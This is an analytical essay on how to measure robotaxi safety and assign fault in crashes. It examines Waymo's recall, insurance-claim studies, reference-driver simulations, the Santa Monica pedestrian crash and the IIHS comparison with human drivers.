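*Waymo's Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the crashes in Koopman's example, in which two robotaxis hit the same towed vehicle in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A robotaxi coming up behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second robotaxi hit the same pickup. Both robotaxis were moving only slightly faster than the pickup, and nobody was hurt.

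Waymo used the word "improperly" for different things in two documents. The recall report says the tow truck was "improperly" driving straight ahead in a lane meant for turning, while the blog post *Waymo's Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) says the pickup was "improperly towed". But both documents also say the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go, because it was pointing in a different direction from the truck pulling it. NHTSA (2024) mentions only the wrong prediction in its description of the problem.

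In his essay, Koopman ridicules Waymo as if it had claimed that its cars had no choice but to hit the pickup. Whatever the first crash reports implied, Waymo admitted the software's error in its public account in February 2024, as well as criticising the tow truck. It had also acted quickly, telling NHTSA about the collisions within four days and starting to update its software five days after that. By the time Waymo filed the recall, all 444 vehicles it covered had the update.

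The case still shows how unreliable an early finding of fault can be. On the day of the crashes, an analyst could have blamed the tow truck driver for both and left them out of the at-fault rate. By February, the same analyst would have had good reason to count both. Blaming bad towing would also have hidden why there were two crashes, which is that every car in the fleet with the same software was liable to make the same mistake when it met that pickup.

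### Dividing a death among the vehicles

If Koopman could have only one metric, it would be deaths per mile, regardless of blame. When a fatal crash involves several vehicles, Koopman divides each death equally among them. A robotaxi in a three-vehicle crash that kills one person is assigned a third of a death, or a seventh if there were seven vehicles.

Dividing a death among the vehicles in a crash gives the right total. If three vehicles were involved and each owner recorded a whole death, their records would show three deaths when only one person had died. Assigning the whole death to the vehicle at fault also gives the right total, as long as one vehicle was at fault. If none was, no one counts the death.

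By this method, Koopman attributed 0.47 deaths to Waymo, 0.33 from a three-vehicle crash and 0.14 from a seven-vehicle one. Koopman compared this with a human figure of 0.63 for 100 million miles and called the two roughly comparable, but stressed that there was far too little data to be confident. The 0.63 is a probability. If human drivers average one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the chance of at least one in that distance is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. Waymo's 0.47 is a number of deaths, so it should be compared with the expected number of deaths for human drivers, which is at least 1.0. Waymo's figure is less than half of that.

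A reader who commented on the essay started from a US rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles and estimated that a perfect driver would still have a rate of about half that, or 0.6, because of other people's mistakes. By that estimate, Waymo would be close to perfect. But the one-half share is a guess, and it is too high if many deaths occur in single-vehicle crashes, since a perfect driver would avoid most of those.

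All of these comparisons are weak evidence because they rest on two crashes. One more death in a two-vehicle crash would have raised Waymo's total from 0.47 to 0.97. The fleet has also driven much of its mileage since the tally was made.

Koopman acknowledges that equal division counts only a third of the death against a robotaxi that causes a three-vehicle crash. Waymo objects that the method gives more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. It counts a whole death against a robotaxi that hits and kills a pedestrian, but only a seventh of a death against one that sets off a seven-car pile-up. Waymo prefers to count how many of its vehicles were in crashes of a given severity and to count human-driven vehicles the same way. This avoids the division, but a crash that injures one person then counts the same as one that injures five. Outsiders couldn't apply Koopman's method to injuries, because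 the federal reports give the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people hurt.

### What "struck" leaves out

When analysts can't establish fault, they often record which vehicle struck the other instead. In the slides that Espeland presented for NHTSA in February 2026, the automated vehicle was the one struck in 191 of 201 reversing crashes (95%) and in 94% of same-direction sideswipes. An analyst who treated "struck" as "not at fault" would remove almost all of these crashes from the automated vehicles' record.

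The label doesn't show where the robotaxi had stopped, how long it had been there or whether other drivers had any warning. Of the sideswiped vehicles with nobody at the wheel, 43% had stopped, 24% were picking up a passenger and 10% were parked, so about three-quarters were probably stationary. (These shares are approximate because the total on the slide doesn't match the number of struck vehicles.) Some had presumably stopped at a red light, where a human driver would have stopped too. Others may have been blocking a lane.

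The open-door crashes show that the labels "striking" and "struck" can be a poor guide to fault. In one, a robotaxi had stopped at the kerb on a one-lane street to drop off a passenger, who opened the rear door on the driver's side as an SUV was passing. The SUV hit the door, so it counts as the striking vehicle, even if the door swung into its path at the last moment. Most people would blame the passenger, but neither label can record that. Espeland's slides make no claim about safety, and a struck share of 94% can't support one.

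Jang found a related pattern in the federal crash files. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated vehicle was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. For crashes in which one vehicle turned into another's path, the shares were 42% and 5%. Robotaxis would produce this pattern if they stopped when they detected a hazard, or if they stopped in places where people don't. Some of the difference may also come from how crashes are recorded. Waymo points out that police data usually treat a parked car as a fixed object and leave it out of the vehicle count.

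Crash narratives provide more direct evidence that a struck vehicle can be to blame. Teoh and colleagues read them and judged separately which vehicle struck the other and which contributed most to the crash. Among the 53 front-to-rear crashes that might have merited a police report, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in about 6% (about three crashes) but likely the primary contributor in 13% (about seven). At least four automated vehicles were therefore hit from behind in crashes to which they were probably the main contributor. That is a small number, but a filter based on which vehicle struck the other would have missed all four.

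### Insurance claims as a measure of fault

Insurers regularly decide who was at fault in a crash. If a driver damages someone else's car, the owner can claim on the driver's third-party liability insurance, which generally pays only if the driver was liable. In *Waymo's New Swiss Re study* (2024), Waymo describes such claims as "a proxy for at-fault collisions".

A big advantage of using claims is that the same filter applies to robotaxis and human drivers. The analyst compares liability claims for both, so the false 90% from the invented city can't arise. The insurer also has money at stake and may be less inclined than a robotaxi company to favor the company.

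Di Lillo and colleagues, from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, published the first comparison of this kind. They compared claims against Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix and San Francisco with claims against private cars in the same postal areas. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) summarises the results as 0.78 property damage claims per million miles for Waymo against 3.26 for human drivers, and no injury claims for Waymo. The second study covered far more driving and added a tougher comparison, with recent cars that have better safety features.

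| Comparison | Waymo miles | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, all human drivers | 3.8 million | 76% lower | None |
| Second study, all human drivers | 25.3 million | 88% lower | 92% lower |
| Second study, cars of model years 2018 to 2021 | 25.3 million | 86% lower | 90% lower |

The first study is based on only three claims, or 0.78 per million miles over 3.8 million miles. Human drivers would have been expected to generate about 12 over the same distance. The second study is much stronger because it covers more than six times as many miles.

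*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* raises another problem with the first study, whose researchers had to estimate how far the insured drivers had driven. If those drivers had driven 20% further than the estimate, the human claim rate would be 2.72 instead of 3.26, and the reduction would be 71% instead of 76%. An error of that size would affect the precise figure but not the conclusion.

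Settlements are harder to correct for. Suppose two companies each have ten minor collisions in which fault is unclear. One pays all ten claims because contesting a claim costs more than paying it. The other contests every claim and pays three. If an analyst counts paid claims, the first company looks more than three times as bad, although the cars drove equally well. Counting every claim filed would treat the two companies alike, but it would include claims that had no merit.

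Koopman notes that when a company pays a large settlement to a badly injured person without admitting anything, outsiders can't tell whether it wanted to limit its financial risk or to avoid a verdict that it was at fault. Insurance data is better here than a count of court verdicts because it may include settled claims, which a verdict count would omit. But if a company pays the other party directly, there may be no insurance claim to count.

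Claims data also don't capture the problem that worries Koopman most, because when a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and another car hits it from behind, the claim will usually be against the other driver. The fleet in the invented city would probably have about 80% fewer liability claims than human drivers, despite being in 25% more crashes.

Waymo's crash figures are well below the human benchmark even when fault is ignored. The reduction is 82% for injury crashes, compared with 92% for injury claims. One would expect a difference in that direction if claims leave out crashes that other people caused. But the two figures cover different periods and count different things, so the ten-point gap doesn't measure the effect of leaving those crashes out. Waymo says on its safety page that it doesn't publish fault for individual collisions because fault is a legal determination, and it refers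 readers to the insurance studies.

### Using struck cars in place of mileage

Most robotaxi companies publish neither their claims nor their mileage. Researchers who want to include them can use a method called quasi-induced exposure, in which the struck cars stand in for miles driven. ("Exposure" here means how much a group of vehicles drives.)

An analyst who doesn't know how much taxis drive in a city can estimate their share of traffic from their share of struck cars, provided that drivers who run into the car ahead do so more or less at random. Suppose taxis make up a tenth of the struck cars, and so about a tenth of traffic, but only a fiftieth of the striking cars. They then strike others about a fifth as often as expected for the amount they drive.

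A group's ratio is the number of two-car rear-end collisions in which its vehicles struck another car, divided by the number in which they were struck. For all drivers together, the ratio is 1, because each collision has one striking car and one struck car. A ratio below 1 suggests that a group strikes others less often than average.

Jang applied this to rear-end crashes of driverless vehicles that involved at least a suspected minor injury, an air bag deployment or a tow, using the coded contact fields to determine which vehicle struck the other. The ratio was 0.121, or about one crash in which the driverless vehicle struck another for every eight in which it was struck, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Other definitions of a serious crash gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. Without Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, but the interval ran from 0.00 to 0.45, so the result is good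 evidence about Waymo but only weak evidence about other companies.

The method has a serious weakness if the way a vehicle drives affects how often others hit it. In another invented example, a company releases an update that makes its cars brake abruptly. The cars strike others as rarely as before, but twice as many drivers run into them.

| | Striking, per million miles | Struck, per million miles | Ratio | All rear-end crashes, per million miles |
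|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fleet before the update | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Fleet after the update | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

After the update, the fleet's rear-end crashes rise by 83%, and it now has more of them than human drivers do. The ratio nevertheless halves, making it seem twice as safe, because the method counts the extra crashes in which the fleet's vehicles were struck as extra driving.

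Jang acknowledges that abrupt braking could bias the ratio, and checks for this by comparing how often automated and human-driven vehicles were stationary when hit. Automated vehicles were stationary far more often in sideswipes and crashes at junctions. But in rear-end crashes, 52% of automated vehicles were stationary, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Jang concludes that the data don't show this bias in rear-end crashes.

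This is a fairly weak check. It could reveal robotaxis that stop in odd places and then get hit. But a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, and so not count as stationary. Abrupt braking could therefore lower the stationary share, and Jang found a difference in that direction. A better test would use the cars' speed in the last few seconds before impact to see how hard they had braked.

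Waymo publishes its mileage, so the shortcut can be checked against per-mile crash rates. Teoh and colleagues counted two crashes in which a driverless Waymo ran into the car ahead and 13 in which another car ran into the Waymo, a ratio of 0.15. Per mile, Waymo's cars struck others 91% less often than human drivers did, so the true figure was 0.09. The shortcut made Waymo look worse than it was because other cars also hit Waymo's cars about 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones. This bias is the opposite of the one in the invented example, but the 40% rests on only 13 crashes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more. For companies that don't publish their mileage, outsiders can't tell which way the shortcut is biased.

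## Counterfactual fault: would another driver have crashed?

An insurer or a court judges the parties to a crash by what they did. An analyst can also ask the counterfactual question of what would have happened if one of them had behaved differently, or if someone else had been driving. This can reveal failures that legal rules miss, such as a car with the right of way taking no action to avoid a wrong-way driver. But nobody can observe what would have happened, so the answer depends on the analyst's assumptions.

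### Two stalled robotaxis

Under the simplest counterfactual test, which lawyers call the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own to produce the harm. Suppose two robotaxis from different companies stall one behind the other in an alley and block an ambulance. If either had kept going, the other would still have blocked the way, so by the but-for test neither company caused the delay.

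The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern solve this in *Responsibility and Blame* by letting the analyst change other facts first. Something counts as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some number of such changes, subject to conditions that rule out spurious causes. Its degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed. In the alley, the analyst has to remove one robotaxi before the delay depends on the other, so k is 1 and each robotaxi has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With three stalled robotaxis, each would have 1/3. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six voters has a degree of 1, because any of them could have changed the result. If the vote is 11–0, five other people have to switch before anyone's vote matters, so each voter has 1/6.

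These degrees needn't add up to 1, so they are not shares of fault. In the Tempe crash, for example, the operator's inattention and the Volvo's disabled automatic braking could each have a degree of 1, since correcting either would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg.

The answer also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Both throws count as causes if the analyst records only who threw, but only Suzy's counts if the analyst also records whose rock hit. Similarly, if a crash form listed two speeding cars but not which one hit the pedestrian, both cars' speeding would count as a cause.

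Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected given what they knew or ought to have known. They imagine a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. Only the marksman with the live bullets is responsible for the death, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, a company that knew its cars often stalled in alleys would deserve more blame than one that had no reason to expect it.

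### What to replace, with whom, and from when

To answer a counterfactual question about a crash, an analyst has to choose what to replace, what to replace it with, and when the replacement starts. To identify simulated contacts, for example, Google replaced the test driver's intervention with the software's driving, starting from the moment the driver took over.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) describes how people chose different counterfactuals after the Tempe crash. The police at first blamed Herzberg for crossing where it was illegal, which implies a comparison with a pedestrian who crossed somewhere else. Others blamed the operator, comparing her with someone who was watching the road. Velodyne, which made the car's laser sensor, pointed out that its product could detect a pedestrian but didn't decide when to brake, which shifts attention to the software. These claims don't contradict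 one another, because each depends on changing a different part of the event.

When the hypothetical driver takes control can matter as much as who that driver is. An attentive operator who took control six seconds before the impact would probably have avoided Herzberg or hit her at a lower speed, but the same person taking control 1.2 seconds before, when the real operator looked up, would almost certainly still have hit her. An engineer who replays a software agent's log to find its decisive mistake also has to choose where to start the replay.

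People don't consider every possible alternative. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a version of the theory that accounts for what is normal, because normality is well known to affect what people call a cause. Robotaxis are still unusual in most places, so people may find it easier to imagine a different action by the robotaxi than by the human driver who hit it, even if the robotaxi did nothing wrong.

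### Waymo's reference driver

To test its software against a human in thousands of situations, a company can use a reference driver model instead of a real person. This computer model simulates how a defined human driver would react. Waymo's model, called NIEON for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", represents a driver who is sober, awake and always looking at the danger.

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, developed the part that predicts when this driver reacts. They argue that a fixed reaction time is unrealistic, because people react quickly to a sudden threat and slowly to one that develops gradually. In their model, a driver has an expectation and acts once there is enough evidence against it. For a car that brakes in front of the driver, the method works like this:

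1. The analyst writes down what the driver would have expected (the car ahead will keep going) and the surprising alternative (it is braking).
2. The analyst watches the video and marks the first surprising sign, such as an unexpected brake light. The analyst then marks the point at which the evidence is conclusive, when the car ahead is growing fast enough in the driver's view. The time between the two is the ramp-up time.
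3. A formula gives the response time, counted from the first surprising sign: 0.63 seconds plus 0.47 times the ramp-up time.
4. The simulated driver brakes, or brakes and swerves. The braking takes a little over a quarter of a second to reach its maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared.
5. The simulation shows whether there is a collision and how severe it is.

The driver responds in 0.63 seconds if the evidence is conclusive at once, and in 1.57 seconds if the evidence takes two seconds to build up.

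Engström and colleagues fitted the formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from a study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 Americans. They had started with 60 events but removed some, including 14 in which the driver had looked away and five in which the driver didn't respond at all. These exclusions make sense for a model of an attentive driver, but they also mean that the model reacts better than a typical sample of people would. They checked the model's predictions against average response times in four driving-simulator experiments. The predictions were in the right order except for two that were close together, and the largest error was 0.8 seconds (2.36 predicted, 3.16 observed).

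The formula covers only rear-end conflicts, though Waymo says it has since fitted similar models for many other situations. Waymo also partly chooses what counts as "a fully attentive human." *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that changing the constant in the formula is conceptually similar to choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

### The Chandler reconstructions

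Waymo's 2021 study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, compared Waymo's software with the people who had actually crashed, rather than with this reference driver. According to the police, many of those people were impaired. Scanlon and colleagues replaced one driver at a time with the software, which turned the 72 crashes into 91 simulations.

| Role that Waymo's software took | Simulations | Collision avoided | Less severe | Much the same |
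|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The perfect result for initiators shows that the software wouldn't have repeated the human mistakes, because it drove in its usual way and didn't speed or run the red lights that had led to many of the original crashes. But a collection of crashes between human drivers can't reveal mistakes that only software would make, like Waymo's wrong prediction about the towed pickup. The responder result is more informative because the software had to deal with someone else's mistake.

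Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reported that the company's software prevented or reduced the severity of 100% of simulated crashes, excluding those in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Including those three simulations lowers the figure to 97% overall, or 92% when the software took the responder's role. The exclusion is defensible because the car was stopped or moving at a constant speed each time, and the announcement reports the three cases further down. Still, the headline figure leaves out simulated crashes based on something like fault.

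*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) later simulated the reference driver in the same crashes. It excluded the three rear-end cases, leaving 36 simulations in the responder role.

| Outcome | Waymo's software | Reference driver |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided before any emergency action was needed | 20 | 20 (taken from Waymo) |
| Avoided by emergency braking or swerving | 12 | 10 |
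| Collision | 4 | 6 |

In the 16 cases that needed emergency action, Waymo's software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the reference driver. It did better in all six cases where the reference driver crashed, mainly because it reacted earlier. In three of those, the reference driver hadn't begun to brake or swerve before impact. This is good evidence that the software reacts quickly, although it avoided only two more collisions than the reference driver.

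The first row of the table matters more, because the reference driver takes over from Waymo's software only once there is a conflict and so inherits the software's speed and position. The 20 collisions avoided by cautious driving are therefore credited to both the software and the reference driver. The comparison can't show whether a real driver would have approached more slowly, or much faster.

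In one of the Chandler crashes, the original driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. Waymo's software approached at the limit, so the reference driver did too. Although attentive and sober, the reference driver couldn't slow down enough, and its estimated risk of serious injury was slightly higher than the original driver's.

An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing that Waymo would use the reconstructions, or for what, which should have limited any bias in Waymo's favor. But Scanlon and colleagues used only one reconstruction of each crash, although the police files varied in detail. They also left out most surrounding traffic and gave the reference driver a single response time in each case. Testing a range of response times would have shown how easily the figure of 10 could have been 9 or 12.

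### How human is a reference driver?

Regulators also use a reference driver. Under United Nations rules on automated driving, they assess whether a system performs at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and the rules include two models to help decide which crashes such a driver could have prevented. If a model brakes too late, regulators using it would excuse automated cars for crashes that a careful person would have avoided. In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) examine how closely these models match a competent and careful driver.

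Other researchers doubt that one account of reaction time covers every kind of conflict. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) argues that drivers who face an oncoming car see the danger, wait, and then respond, depending on how much time and room they have and how uncertain they are. Waymo's model can represent some of this delay through a longer ramp-up time, but it assumes a single, decisive manoeuvre. The reference driver avoided every head-on collision in the Chandler comparison, but a real driver who waited to see whether the other car would move back might not have.

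A realistic model also has to predict which manoeuvre a person would choose and how well they would carry it out. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* proposes a new model because existing ones did not capture choice, timing and execution together across different situations.

Even a simulation that ends without a collision can be misleading. *OnCue* (2026) tested how driving software responds to road users who emerge from behind an obstacle. In 29 situations with a cyclist, one system avoided a collision when it had one second to respond but crashed when it had three, although more time should have helped. In the one-second tests, the car was typically about a second ahead of the planned timing and could pass before the cyclist arrived, so it may have avoided the collision by being early rather than by responding well.

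### The Santa Monica crash

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts, based partly on video from the car and a school security camera.

The robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left, and was driving north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a Chevrolet Suburban. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries. The weather was clear and the road dry. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet before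 the point of impact.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* adds that the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed the car from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo, its "peer-reviewed model" shows a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says this difference demonstrates its safety benefit.

KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the phrase "peer-reviewed model" to a Waymo blog post from 2022. Reviewers can assess the model in general, but those in 2022 couldn't have checked the speeds, distances and timings that Waymo entered for a crash in 2026.

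Braking 0.3 seconds later could account for the difference between an impact at 6 mph and one at 14 mph. This estimate is an illustration, not a reconstruction, and assumes that both drivers brake at a constant 7 metres per second squared and that the point of contact stays the same. The braking distance is the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds, divided by twice the deceleration. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human driver therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, a distance a car covers in 0.3 seconds at 17 mph.

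A human taking 0.3 seconds longer to react than Waymo's software is entirely plausible. But the result of the calculation changes greatly if the human approaches at a different speed. Suppose the human takes 0.63 seconds to start braking, the shortest time in Waymo's rear-end formula, and the software takes 0.33. Suppose also the girl comes into view when the car is the same distance away in both cases, which works out at 6.1 metres.

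| Driver | Approach speed | Delay before braking | Speed at the point of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 17 mph | 0.33 seconds | 6 mph |
| Human | 17 mph | 0.63 seconds | 14 mph |
| Human | 25 mph | 0.63 seconds | 25 mph (no time to brake) |
| Human | 15 mph | 0.63 seconds | 10 mph |
| Human | 12 mph | 0.63 seconds | Stops 0.7 metres short |

The driver in the last row reacts more slowly than the software but doesn't hit the girl. This result hardly depends on the delays chosen. A human who approaches at 12 mph and reacts 0.3 seconds more slowly than the software could stop in time as long as the software takes more than about 0.03 seconds to start braking.

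Waymo's claim may therefore be correct without settling whether a careful human would have hit the girl. That depends on whether the human is assumed to approach at 17 mph, as Waymo's reference driver normally is. A careful person might have slowed to 12 mph beside a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time. Scanlon and colleagues say that the model doesn't cover how a driver deals with hidden areas, and that its results should be used only to judge how the software reacts after a conflict has begun.

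Holding the speed fixed can also be unfair to Waymo. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. In the illustration, a human driving at the 25 mph limit hits the girl before starting to brake. A survey of how fast people drive past the school at drop-off time would help show which row is most realistic.

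The choice could greatly change a crash statistic. Suppose a fleet had ten crashes like this one, and an analyst counted only those that an attentive human would have avoided. The count would be zero if the analyst kept the approach speed at 17 mph, and ten if the analyst assumed the human would have approached at 12 mph.

The girl was moving too. She came from the robotaxi's left, and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had crossed most of its path. A car that arrived a fraction of a second later might have missed her even without stopping. A slower approach could therefore have given her time to get clear, as well as making it easier for the car to stop. A full simulation would have to include her speed as well as the car's.

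### What the federal investigators are asking

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation five days after the crash. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that the agency would examine whether the robotaxi "exercised appropriate caution" and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools. Those questions are largely about what the robotaxi did before the girl appeared, which a comparison of reaction times doesn't measure. NHTSA also noted that other children and a crossing guard were nearby, both of which might have led a careful driver to slow down.

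In its first notice, NHTSA said the girl had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later reported that she crossed between two vehicles queued at a stop sign. The difference matters for fault because a double-parked driver could easily be assigned part of the blame, whereas a driver waiting at a stop sign has done nothing wrong.

The NTSB had still not published a probable cause by September 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result. NHTSA opened a query in November into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses, but that is separate from the Santa Monica case (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

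### What would make the 14 mph claim checkable

Waymo's account of the crash gives the robotaxi's approach speed, its speed at impact and the hypothetical human driver's speed at impact. Checking the last figure would require several more facts.

| Information needed | Why it matters | What Waymo's account gives |
|---|---|---|
| The human's approach speed, and the reason for choosing it | The illustration gives anything from no collision to an impact at 25 mph | Not stated |
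| When the girl became visible, and how far away the car was | This determines how much time either driver had | The software detected her "immediately", with no time or distance |
| The human's response time, and the data behind it | In the illustration, 0.1 seconds either way changes 14 mph to about 12 or 16 | "Fully attentive", with no figure |
| How hard the human brakes, and whether they swerve | Harder braking lowers the impact speed, and swerving might avoid the girl | Not stated |
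| How the girl moves in the simulation | She might get clear before a slower car arrives | Not stated |
| The range of results from plausible inputs | A single figure hides the uncertainty | One figure, "approximately 14 mph" |

A company that makes such claims about many crashes should publish the full list of crashes it simulated, including any in which the reference driver did better than its software. Otherwise it could report only the favorable comparisons. It should choose the reference driver's settings before it knows the results, because a small change in response time can change whether the reference driver avoids a crash.

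Waymo may have good reasons not to release video of a child, but it could publish the measurements without the video. The NTSB has video from both the school and the car, so its final report could also give the likely outcome at several approach speeds, including the speed at which parents usually drive down that street.

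## Building a fair comparison with human drivers

A reference driver model puts an imaginary driver into one crash. To judge a whole fleet, analysts usually compare its crash rate with a human baseline. Data on the robotaxis' crashes comes from reports that their operator must file, while data on human drivers' crashes comes mostly from police records. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that these sources differ in so many ways that dividing each count by mileage isn't enough. Depending on the adjustments, the same Waymo crashes over 50 million miles can make its cars look four times as crash-prone as human drivers or 68% less crash-prone.

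### What has to match on both sides

| Mismatch | Effect on the robotaxi's record |
|---|---|
| The robotaxi's count includes scrapes too minor for a police report | Looks worse |
| People don't report all their crashes | Looks worse |
| The human figure counts crashes, but the robotaxi's counts vehicles in crashes | Looks worse |
| The human figure includes freeways and quiet suburbs where the robotaxi doesn't drive | Usually looks worse |
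| The human figure includes snow, which the robotaxi avoids | Looks better |
| The analyst treats any tow as a sign of a serious crash | Looks worse |
| Many robotaxis are empty, so fewer people can get hurt | Looks better |
| Only the robotaxi's crashes go through a fault filter | Looks better |

A company has a strong incentive to correct the mismatches that make it look worse, so a reader should first check how it handled weather, empty cars and fault.

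The reporting threshold and underreporting are separate problems. States typically require drivers to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. But many people don't report crashes above the threshold, sometimes because they fear higher insurance premiums, as Carrier Management notes. Teoh and colleagues cite an NHTSA estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019 went unreported to the police, including about a third of those with injuries. An analyst who matches the threshold but ignores underreporting will still make human drivers look too safe.

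Analysts can add an estimate of unreported crashes to the human count. If 32% of injury crashes are unreported, they divide the recorded number by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The correction is much larger and less certain for crashes that only damage property. Waymo's safety page gives the unreported share of these crashes as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, although it attributes both figures to the same NHTSA study. The first would multiply the human count by 2.5 and the second by 3.3. This is a good reason to compare injury crashes instead, or crashes in which an air bag deployed.

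The unit of counting is easier to overlook. When two human drivers collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so its crash rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles among human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. An analyst who compares robotaxis with the lower figure makes them look about 1.8 times as bad as they should.

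The baseline also depends on which drivers it includes. An average of all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, is the right comparison for estimating how robotaxis change today's roads, but it is easier to beat than a sober, attentive driver. Nobody knows how many miles sober drivers drive, so analysts can't calculate their crash rate and have to use reference driver models instead.

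### How IIHS compared Waymo with human drivers

The most careful outside comparison so far is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS. They started with 1,692 federal records on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 for at least one of three reasons: 88 had not happened on a public road, 107 involved a human driving, and 76 weren't really crashes, such as a car being struck by the arm of a parking gate. They also excluded two incidents whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

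The three researchers read the narrative of each crash and asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" This question accounts for both the reporting threshold and underreporting, because a reasonable person might not report a crash even when the law requires it. The researchers tried to ignore the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They accepted a coding if two of the three agreed, and they discussed the rest. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes, "maybe" for 79 and "no" for 577. Counting "yes" and "maybe" together, they classified 159 crashes (22%) as possibly police-reportable.

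Only Waymo had published enough mileage to calculate a rate. Its driverless cars were in 64 of the 159 crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

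| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Austin's result means little because it is based on two crashes in about half a million miles. San Francisco's result could mean that Waymo's cars cope less well there, but the human figure looks suspiciously low. In San Francisco, 53% of recorded human crashes involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco's records leave out more minor crashes. Arizona's lower damage threshold may also contribute to the difference. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 76% lower than the human rate, though that is based on only five Waymo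 crashes.

The human baseline for San Francisco also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. The federal mileage estimates that IIHS used are also not very stable. In 2024 the estimate for human drivers fell by almost a fifth in Phoenix and rose by more than a quarter in San Francisco, perhaps because of an error or a change in state reporting. A lower mileage estimate raises the calculated human crash rate, which makes Waymo look better by comparison, and a higher estimate has the opposite effect. Teoh and colleagues checked and found that these changes didn't affect their conclusions.

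### The same crashes, corrected step by step

The IIHS sample contained 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, or 7.4 per million miles, before the coders judged which crashes people would report to the police. That rate is about four times the national figure of 1.9 for human drivers, but the two are not directly comparable. The table corrects the comparison one factor at a time, and each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it.

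| Correction | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 1.9 | About 4 times as high |
| Count human-driven vehicles in crashes, not crashes | 7.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 times as high |
| Use the same cities and leave out freeways | 7.4 | 4.06 | 1.8 times as high |
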